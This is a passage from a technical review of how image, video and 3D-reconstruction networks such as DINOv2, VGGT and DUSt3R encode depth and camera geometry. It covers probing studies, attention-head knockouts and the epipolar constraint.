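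Chen and colleagues then tested whether the generator uses this information. They kept the prompt and starting noise the same, shifted the main object's region by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, and adjusted the activations in the first five steps until the probe's output matched the shifted region. Across 1,855 runs, the median Dice coefficient between the object and the intended region was 0.69 for the new pictures, compared with 0.46 for the originals. Shifting the whole depth map in the same way reduced the median error relative to the intended map from 1.02 to 0.63.

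The generator therefore responds to the information that the probes read. But shifting a depth map across the picture mainly tests the two-dimensional layout. In a closer test of depth itself, Chen and colleagues inserted a second object into the depth map and moved it further away. In the examples shown, the new object did look more distant. However, they had also shrunk its outline in the depth map to match perspective, so its smaller size in the picture is not evidence that the generator applies perspective itself.

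El Banani and colleagues confirmed that Stable Diffusion represents depth, this time using real photographs with measured depth, although they used a later version of the network and a stronger probe. They also showed that DINOv2, which doesn't generate images, represents depth better. Stable Diffusion's features mostly fail to match points between views taken from very different angles, so its depth is better described as a separate depth map for each picture than as a model of the scene shared across pictures.

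### Adding attention between views

An encoder that processes each photograph alone has no way to compare them. Segre, Hirschorn and Avidan (2025), in *Multi-View Foundation Models*, changed this by adding an attention layer after every block of an existing encoder. In these new layers, called adapters, every patch can take information from every patch in all the photographs. The adapter's result h is added to the original vector z:

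z ← z + W h

The matrix W starts at zero, so before training the network behaves exactly like the original encoder. Each patch also receives six numbers that give the origin and direction of its viewing ray relative to the first camera, so the network has the position of each camera.

Simply training the network to give matching points equal vectors would fail, because it could give every point the same vector. Segre and colleagues instead compare a point's vector with all positions u in the other image and turn the similarities S(u) into probabilities. The predicted match is the average position

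x̂ = Σ_u softmax(S(u)/τ) u

where τ controls how strongly the best matches dominate. The loss is the distance from x̂ to the true match. A second loss keeps the vectors close to those of the original encoder, so that they remain useful for tasks such as recognising objects.

Segre and colleagues applied this to the small version of DINOv2 and trained it on 230 indoor scenes. The average matching error fell from 0.103 to 0.025 on 50 new scenes from the same collection, and from 0.140 to 0.078 on a varied set of other scenes and objects. The original DINOv2's error grows steadily with the angle between the views, while the adapted network's error stays nearly flat, even at the widest angles tested.

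Much of the gain comes from training with the matching loss rather than from attention between views. With this loss but no adapters, the network still processes each photograph alone, and its error on the indoor scenes is already 0.035. Adapters lower the error to 0.026 and viewing rays to 0.025. The original DINOv2's poor matching is therefore largely due to its training. An encoder can learn vectors that change much less with viewpoint even without seeing the other photograph.

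The same method works on other encoders.

| Encoder | Original error | Error after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.103 | 0.031 |
| CLIP | 0.151 | 0.030 |
| SAM, trained to outline objects | 0.185 | 0.024 |

Before the new training, DINOv3's error is about the same as DINOv2's, even though the DINOv3 model tested is larger. Better depth estimation has not brought better matching between views here. After the training, CLIP is as accurate as DINOv3 despite starting much worse, which suggests that the training supplies most of the consistency rather than merely uncovering what the encoder already had.

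Segre and colleagues also probed for surface normals in one shared frame, the axes of the first camera. If a second camera is turned 90 degrees from the first, the normal of a wall facing the second camera points straight at that camera but sideways along the first camera's axes. The network or the probe must therefore relate the two cameras to predict the normal correctly. On NAVI, 25.1% of the adapted network's normals were within 11.25 degrees of the true direction, compared with 15.6% for DINOv2, and the typical error fell from 56 to 32 degrees.

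This is a better test of shared geometry than ordinary normals, but it favors the adapted network, whose viewing rays contain the camera directions needed to convert normals from one frame to another. DINOv2's features lack those directions. Segre and colleagues don't report results on normals for their version without viewing rays. Those results would show how much of the improvement remains when the network has to estimate the cameras itself.

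### Video generators

A video shows the same scene from many positions, so relating views to one another can help a network trained on videos. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, tested this by training the same kind of probe on the frozen activations of several networks. The probe receives the activations for four frames and predicts a depth map for each frame, the position of each camera, and a point map in the first camera's coordinates. It has four attention blocks, so it can compute some of the geometry itself.

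The networks include V-JEPA, a self-supervised video encoder, and WAN2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. For comparison, Huang and colleagues probed DINOv2, which processes each frame alone, and Fast3R, which learned to predict point maps directly. The table gives errors after scaling all scenes to a common size, with the point errors multiplied by ten.

| Network | Points, objects | Depth, objects | Points, large scenes | Depth, large scenes |
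|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.559 | 0.209 | 2.814 | 0.534 |
| V-JEPA | 0.439 | 0.214 | 1.576 | 0.613 |
| WAN2.1 | 0.284 | 0.151 | 1.051 | 0.323 |
| Fast3R | 0.262 | 0.145 | 1.379 | 0.514 |

On large scenes, DINOv2 is better than V-JEPA at depth but much worse at placing points from different views in a shared coordinate frame. Tests based on nearest matches show the same gap between describing one view and relating several, but this comparison uses a trained readout.

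WAN2.1 comes close to Fast3R on objects and beats it on large scenes, although it was trained without three-dimensional data. Fast3R was trained on the dataset that contains the object videos, but not on the one that contains the large scenes. Both tests use as ground truth the predictions of VGGT, a reconstruction network that received all the frames, so the errors measure agreement with VGGT rather than with physical measurements.

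The comparison with DINOv2 also favours the video networks because they process a longer clip, even though the probe receives activations for only four frames. Those activations can include information from the frames in between, where the camera has moved only a little, while DINOv2's contain information from the four frames alone. Giving the DINOv2 probe the intermediate frames as well would show how much of the gap this difference explains.

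The geometry is easiest to read from the middle layers of the generators, after adding a small amount of noise to the video. Huang and colleagues suggest that the last layers specialise in producing pixels. Going from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters lowers WAN2.1's point error by 23%, but the larger version of another generator, CogVideoX, is 2% worse than the smaller one. WAN2.1's developers also trained the larger version on additional high-quality data, so size may not be the cause of its improvement.

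Aether, a version of CogVideoX trained further on three-dimensional targets, has lower errors than the original on large scenes but slightly higher errors on objects. Huang and colleagues think this is because the additional training used mostly large synthetic scenes.

All these results come from reading activations, so they do not show whether the video generators use the geometry to generate frames. Chen and colleagues' intervention could be extended to test this by changing an object's position in the activations for one frame. If the object also moved correctly in the other frames, the generator would be using a representation shared across frames.

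## DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3: camera geometry from several views

DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3 reconstruct a scene from several photographs in a single pass. Unlike most image encoders, they were trained on scenes with known geometry. Older programs match points between the photographs, calculate the cameras' positions from the matches, and then calculate depths. A trained network might do something similar in its layers, or it might rely mostly on what such scenes usually look like. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) tests this by searching all three networks for the matrix that links matched points to camera positions.

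### How two cameras constrain a point

The point that a pixel shows in one photograph could lie anywhere along a ray from the camera. In a second camera's image, that ray appears as a line, called the epipolar line, and the matching pixel must lie on it.

Suppose two identical cameras face the same way, the second 0.2 metres to the right of the first, each with a focal length of 500 pixels. A point at a depth of 2 metres lies 0.4 metres to the right of the first camera's viewing axis and 0.3 metres below it. In the first photograph it appears 500 × 0.4 / 2 = 100 pixels to the right of the image centre and 75 pixels below. The point is only 0.2 metres to the right of the second camera's axis, so in the second photograph it appears 50 pixels to the right and 75 below. A point on the same ray from the first camera, but at a depth of 4 metres, would appear in the second photograph 75 pixels to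 the right and 75 below. The ray's epipolar line is therefore a horizontal row of pixels, and the 50-pixel shift between the two photographs gives the first point's depth: 500 × 0.2 / 50 = 2 metres.

For cameras in any position, the rule is

x₂ᵀ F x₁ = 0

F = K₂⁻ᵀ [t]ₓ R K₁⁻¹

Here F is the fundamental matrix, x₁ and x₂ are matching pixels, each written as (u, v, 1), and K₁ and K₂ are the cameras' intrinsics. R and t convert a point's coordinates X₁ in the first camera's frame to its coordinates X₂ = RX₁ + t in the second's. The matrix [t]ₓ gives the cross product with t, and K₂⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of K₂. *Epipolar Geometry and the Fundamental Matrix*, a chapter of Hartley and Zisserman's standard textbook, and TU Delft's *Course Notes 3* give the same formula. Bratulić and colleagues print K₂ᵀ and K₁ᵀ in place of K₂⁻ᵀ and K₁⁻¹, apparently by mistake.

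The rule holds because X₂, RX₁ and t lie in one plane, so X₂ · (t × RX₁) = 0. The vector K⁻¹x is X divided by its depth, and this scaling does not affect whether the product is zero. In the example, R is the identity and t is (−0.2, 0, 0), so the rule becomes 0.0004(v₂ − v₁) = 0, and both pixels must be in the same row.

The fundamental matrix F depends only on the cameras, not on the scene. It has nine entries but seven degrees of freedom, because its overall scale doesn't matter and its determinant is always zero. The determinant is zero because all epipolar lines in a photograph meet at one point, the image of the other camera's centre. F can also be calculated from matching pixels, without knowing the cameras. Each matching pair gives one linear equation for the nine entries, so eight pairs are usually enough. A network could therefore arrive at F either by matching points or by estimating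 the cameras in some other way.

### What each network learns to predict

DUSt3R passes both photographs through the same encoder and then through two decoders, one per photograph. In each of the 12 decoder blocks, the patches of a photograph first attend to one another and then to the patches of the other photograph, a step known as cross-attention. The only training targets are the two point maps, both in the first camera's axes. The loss for each pixel is

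C ℓ − α log C

where ℓ is the error of the predicted point, C is the network's confidence and α is a constant. Lowering C reduces the penalty for errors at difficult pixels, such as sky, but raises the second term. DUSt3R doesn't output camera positions, though a program can calculate them from the point maps. Its developers, Wang and colleagues, point out that nothing forces the point maps to fit a physically possible camera.

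VGGT (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has about 1.2 billion parameters and takes from one to hundreds of photographs as input. It starts from the patch vectors of DINOv2, whose features on their own match points poorly between distant viewpoints. It gives each photograph a camera token, which is an extra vector that belongs to no patch, and four similar vectors that it discards at the end. These extra vectors have different starting values for the first photograph than for the rest, to mark its camera as the origin of the shared coordinates.

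The network then alternates two kinds of attention, 24 layers of each. In frame-wise attention, the patches and tokens of a photograph attend only to one another. In global attention, they attend to those of every photograph. A final readout turns each camera token into nine numbers: four for the camera's rotation, three for its position and two for its field of view, which determines the focal length. Other readouts use the patch vectors to predict depth maps, point maps and features for tracking points between photographs. The training loss is

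L = L_camera + L_depth + L_points + 0.05 L_track

These targets overlap, but training on all of them still made VGGT more accurate. Combining its predicted depths and cameras gives more accurate 3D points than its point-map readout does.

Depth Anything 3 also has camera tokens but predicts depth maps and ray maps, which give each pixel's line of sight. It processes the photographs separately until layer 9, where global attention begins.

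### Fundamental matrices at every layer

Bratulić and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict the nine entries of F for a pair of images. Each probe had two layers with 512 hidden units. Its input was the camera tokens for VGGT and Depth Anything 3, and the average of the decoder's features for DUSt3R. The data came from three collections of real photographs and from computer-rendered objects. The researchers trained a separate set of probes for each collection and tested them on unseen scenes.

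The score is the square root of the Sampson error,

(x₂ᵀFx₁)² / ( a₁² + a₂² + b₁² + b₂² )

where a₁ and a₂ are the first two entries of Fx₁, and b₁ and b₂ are those of Fᵀx₂. It is roughly the distance that the two pixels would have to move to satisfy the rule. If two pixels in the parallel-camera example are 2 rows apart, the Sampson error is 2² / (1 + 1) = 2 and its root is 1.4 pixels, the same as moving each pixel by one row. Moving a pixel along its row doesn't change the score. A perfect F therefore says nothing about whether the network has the right depths. Errors below 1 to 2 pixels are typical of well-calibrated cameras.

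In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the error falls sharply around layers 12 to 14 and then declines slowly until the end. In DUSt3R, it is already low in the first decoder blocks and rises slightly in the last ones. The probes could output any nine numbers, but their matrices come closest to having a zero determinant around the layers where the error drops. A linear probe shows the same trends with larger errors, so the sharp drop doesn't depend on using the more powerful probe.

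The early layers also act as a control. In DTU, one of the collections, every object is photographed from the same 49 positions, so a probe might learn which matrices are common there without any information about the image pair. If that were enough to produce a low error, the error would be low in VGGT's early layers too, but it remains high there.

### What the training targets already imply

Bratulić and colleagues chose F partly because no network in their study was trained to predict it. But VGGT is trained to predict each camera's rotation, position and field of view, which together determine F. Because the first camera is the origin, the rotation and position predicted for the second are R and t, up to convention. A probe on the last layer should therefore succeed if VGGT predicts cameras reasonably well. The same is true of Depth Anything 3, because its ray maps determine the camera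 parameters, and of DUSt3R, because placing the second photograph's points in the first camera's coordinates requires the relative rotation and position of the two cameras.

The probe also can't distinguish a network that stores F from one that stores R, t and the focal lengths separately, because the entries of F are sums of products of these quantities, which a probe with a hidden layer can approximate. VGGT more likely stores them separately, since its camera readout needs each one. So the probes are better evidence that the layers contain the relation between the cameras than that they contain F itself.

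The layer where the information appears is more revealing, because the training targets apply to the last layer and don't require a jump at layer 13. Each network's design partly determines that layer, however. Depth Anything 3 cannot compare photographs before layer 9, and DUSt3R cannot do so before its decoder. Both encode the cameras' relation soon after they begin combining information across photographs. VGGT is more interesting because it combines this information from the start, yet F stays hard to read for about a dozen layers.

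### Attention heads that match points

If VGGT calculates the cameras from matched points, it should match them first. Bratulić and colleagues looked for this matching in the attention between photographs. For each patch in one photograph, they found the patch in the other that receives the most attention, and counted how often the two patches show the same part of the scene.

VGGT has 24 global layers with 16 heads each. Its heads match points strongly from about layer 10 to about layer 16, starting a few layers before F becomes readable. Depth Anything 3 also matches best in its middle layers, in all three model sizes examined. In DUSt3R, several heads match points from the first decoder block. VGGT and Depth Anything 3 use the same heads in both directions, but DUSt3R's two decoders differ, and more heads match from the second photograph to the first than the other way round.

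VGGT's early layers match parts of the same kind rather than the same physical point. A chair leg in one photograph attends to a chair leg in the other, but not necessarily to the same one. Bratulić and colleagues also compared patch vectors, using photographs of different animals and objects with labelled parts. Vectors for parts of the same kind are most similar in early layers and become less similar after the matching heads appear, while vectors for the same physical point in different images become more similar. VGGT seems to start with the part matching that DINOv2's features already allow, then replace it with matching of exact points.

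VGGT's tracking loss directly rewards some of this matching, since it requires features that identify the same point in several photographs. But that loss has a weight of only 0.05, and DUSt3R develops matching heads without one, so predicting point maps in shared coordinates seems to be enough.

Two later papers describe the same transition in VGGT's attention. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), which introduces a successor to VGGT, shows that global attention in layer 13 is sparse, with most of the weight on a few pairs of patches. *RegimeVGGT* (2026) reports that attention between photographs is diffuse in the early layers and concentrated in the middle ones. Matching should produce sparse attention, but so would a head that always attends to the same few patches.

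### Switching off the matching heads

Bratulić and colleagues tested whether the networks depend on these heads by setting parts of the heads' attention to zero, at four levels, and calculating F from the cameras the networks then predicted.

| Level | What is set to zero |
|---|---|
| Whole head | All of the head's attention |
| Image map | Its attention to the other photograph |
| Block | Attention from a patch to a 5 × 5 block around the true match |
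| Patch | Attention from a patch to the true match only |

Switching off the best matching heads in VGGT and Depth Anything 3 raised the Sampson error so much that the predictions were useless. In VGGT, switching off four heads in a single layer, about 1% of all global heads, caused substantial damage. Switching off heads in randomly chosen early or late layers made little difference.

In DUSt3R, the early blocks matter most, and matching begins there. But when Bratulić and colleagues switched off whole heads or image maps, 72% of the runs gave no valid camera position. The errors they report at those two levels come from the other 28%, probably the less damaged runs. A network that produces no usable camera may also have broken down more generally, so the block-level and patch-level results are better evidence for DUSt3R.

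The narrower interventions are more convincing for the other networks too, because removing a whole head removes everything it does, while the patch-level intervention removes only its attention to the true match. The narrower interventions do less damage, but the damage follows the same pattern. For some combinations of heads, the patch-level intervention has little effect, probably because the patches next to the true match provide nearly the same information.

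The random control heads come from other layers, so switching off any four heads in VGGT's middle layers might do as much damage as switching off the matching ones. Switching off non-matching heads in the same layer would test this. The knockouts also cover only rendered objects, because the narrow levels require the true match of every patch. Bratulić and colleagues accept that the heads may do more than matching.

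The knockouts show that VGGT's predicted cameras depend on a small group of heads that match points. They don't show that the network uses F as an intermediate step, because they measure only the effect on the final cameras. They are still much stronger evidence than the probes alone, since a network that estimated the cameras from the general look of the photographs would not be expected to depend on those heads.

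The early layers may matter more than the random controls suggest. *GPA-VGGT* (2026) describes a faster variant of VGGT, AVGGT, that replaces the early global layers with frame-wise ones, on the grounds that photographs are aligned through a few precise matches. *RegimeVGGT* tested such a replacement with linear probes for depth, surface normals and point maps, counting only what the probes gained over simple two-dimensional image cues. The probes recovered less of this geometry after the replacement. This is compatible with the result of Bratulić and colleagues, who switched off selected heads and measured the cameras, while *RegimeVGGT* replaced every global layer up to a cutoff and measured the surfaces. Exchanging information between photographs early could help with the shape of surfaces without being essential for locating the cameras.

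*What VGGT Knows About Overlap* (2026) trained a readout on VGGT's frozen features to predict whether two photographs show any of the same surfaces. The readout relies only on late layers, and layer 17 is especially useful for rejecting pairs that don't overlap. This is consistent with the network first matching points and then encoding whether the matching succeeded.

### How DUSt3R moves the second view into place

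DUSt3R has no camera token, so its patch features must jointly encode how the cameras are related. *Understanding Multi-View Transformers* (Stary, Gaubil and colleagues, 2025) traces this information through the decoder of a small DUSt3R variant, using a probe trained after every attention and MLP layer to predict one patch's part of the point map. Each probe is a five-layer MLP, but it receives only that patch's features, so it cannot compare patches to work out how the cameras are related.

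The encoder's output contains a good estimate of the shape of the scene in the first photograph, before any information has passed between the two photographs. The decoder then moves the second photograph's points into place. For an easy pair of photographs of a hydrant, the rotation was correct after one decoder block, and later blocks corrected the scale and position. Harder pairs took three to six blocks. For one pair taken from opposite sides of a tree stump, the decoder never moved the points to the right place.

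Cross-attention moves patches of the second photograph that both cameras can see towards their matches in the first, which distorts the shape predicted from the second photograph. Self-attention then moves the remaining patches to follow them and restores the shape. Stary and colleagues measured this by rotating and shifting each predicted point map onto the true one, so that only errors in shape remained. Self-attention layers lowered this error by 94% of its value at the start of the decoder, while cross-attention layers raised it by 11% and MLP layers by 7%.

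DUSt3R also refines its matches from one decoder block to the next. In the first block, five of the 12 cross-attention heads match patches. For the best head at each block, the share of matches correct to within one patch rose from 40% at the start to over 60% after six blocks. In one example, early heads match an armrest to the wrong one among similar chairs, and later heads find the correct match. Classical programs usually finalize the matches before reconstruction begins, but DUSt3R can use a rough reconstruction to improve them, much as AlphaFold2's alignment and pair representation update each other.

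Stary and colleagues doubt that DUSt3R calculates one overall camera position and applies it to all patches. If it did, some vectors would have to collect that position and distribute it. Four self-attention heads in the second decoder block attend to the same few patches whatever the query, so those patches' vectors are good candidates. But switching these connections off did not change the relative camera position in the output.

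That is weak evidence for a negative conclusion, because the test covers only four heads in one block, and the network could distribute the same information through other heads or repeat the step in the next block. But the result does show why a successful probe for F needs careful interpretation. Bratulić and colleagues averaged DUSt3R's features over all patches before probing, and that average contains information about where many patches lie in the first camera's axes. The probe could derive the relation between the cameras from those positions even if DUSt3R itself never does. VGGT has to output a single estimate of that relation, so its camera token represents it explicitly.

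### Hidden patches and identical objects

A network that matches points can still depend on learned expectations about what it sees. Bratulić and colleagues tested this on VGGT by placing white squares, each 3 × 3 patches in size, over parts of one of two photographs. The cameras were only 10 to 25 degrees apart. About half of the heads that had found the correct match for a patch still found it when the patch was covered. VGGT's predicted cameras barely changed, while two methods that calculate F from SIFT and SuperGlue matches became clearly less accurate.

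They attribute the surviving matches to a kind of inpainting, perhaps inherited from DINOv2's training on hidden patches. They also call this hallucination, because the covered photograph contains no evidence of what lies behind the square. But the surrounding patches still indicate where the match should be, because neighbouring patches on a surface move by similar amounts between viewpoints this close. A network could therefore place the hidden patch between its visible neighbours without knowing what it looks like. Covering the edge of an object in front of a distant wall would be a more informative test, since the neighbours on the two sides would move by very different amounts.

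The stable cameras are even less surprising, because eight good matches are enough to estimate F and most of the object remained visible. The other two methods apparently used all their matches, including any false ones near the white squares, so the comparison partly measures how robust each method is to false matches.

The symmetry test used identical bottles, bowls and similar objects arranged in a circle. From most positions, every object looks the same, so a classical program can't match the objects between images. VGGT still did comparatively well when light from one side cast shadows, but every method failed when the lighting was symmetrical too.

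VGGT's success with shadows shows that it can use faint cues from the whole picture. Its failure without them is harder to interpret, because nothing in those photographs distinguishes one camera position from another. A network relying purely on learned expectations would fail too, so the failure may not be a sign, as Bratulić and colleagues take it to be, that VGGT is bound by the limits of geometry.

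Changes in lighting separate the two explanations better, because they leave the geometry unchanged. VGGT performed well under most of them, and under all of them when both photographs changed in the same way. It failed more often when only one photograph had neon or rainbow-coloured light, or light from above that removed the shadows. Its geometry therefore depends on matches that depend on appearance. Correct geometry applied to wrong matches gives wrong camera estimates, so a learned geometric mechanism wouldn't guarantee that a network is as robust as classical pipelines in unfamiliar conditions, although Bratulić and colleagues write that it would. The classical pipelines were less robust than VGGT in most of these tests, though for closely spaced parallel cameras they were more accurate whenever they succeeded.

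### When the photographs don't overlap enough

A method based only on matching cannot recover a scene from photographs that share no surfaces. Wang, Chen and colleagues show an example in which VGGT correctly recovers the scene from two photographs with no overlap, while DUSt3R fails. They also show an oil painting, for which VGGT predicts the depth of the painted scene and DUSt3R predicts a slightly distorted plane. The painting itself is flat, so VGGT's output here follows what such pictures usually depict. These are selected examples, but they show that VGGT can produce plausible geometry without matching.

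The same ability can also cause errors. *When Wider Views Fail* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested several reconstruction networks on a fixed number of photographs spread over increasingly wide angles. The reconstructions became much worse as the angles widened. Parts of the surface were missing, as expected when fewer points appear in two photographs, but the networks also produced geometry that the photographs don't support. A program that relied only on matching points between photographs would mostly leave gaps there.

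*Refin3R* (2026) also says that such networks' predictions often disagree between views when nothing enforces geometric consistency, especially in unfamiliar scenes. Matching heads provide evidence about the cameras, but no layer checks that the final points and cameras satisfy x₂ᵀFx₁ = 0.
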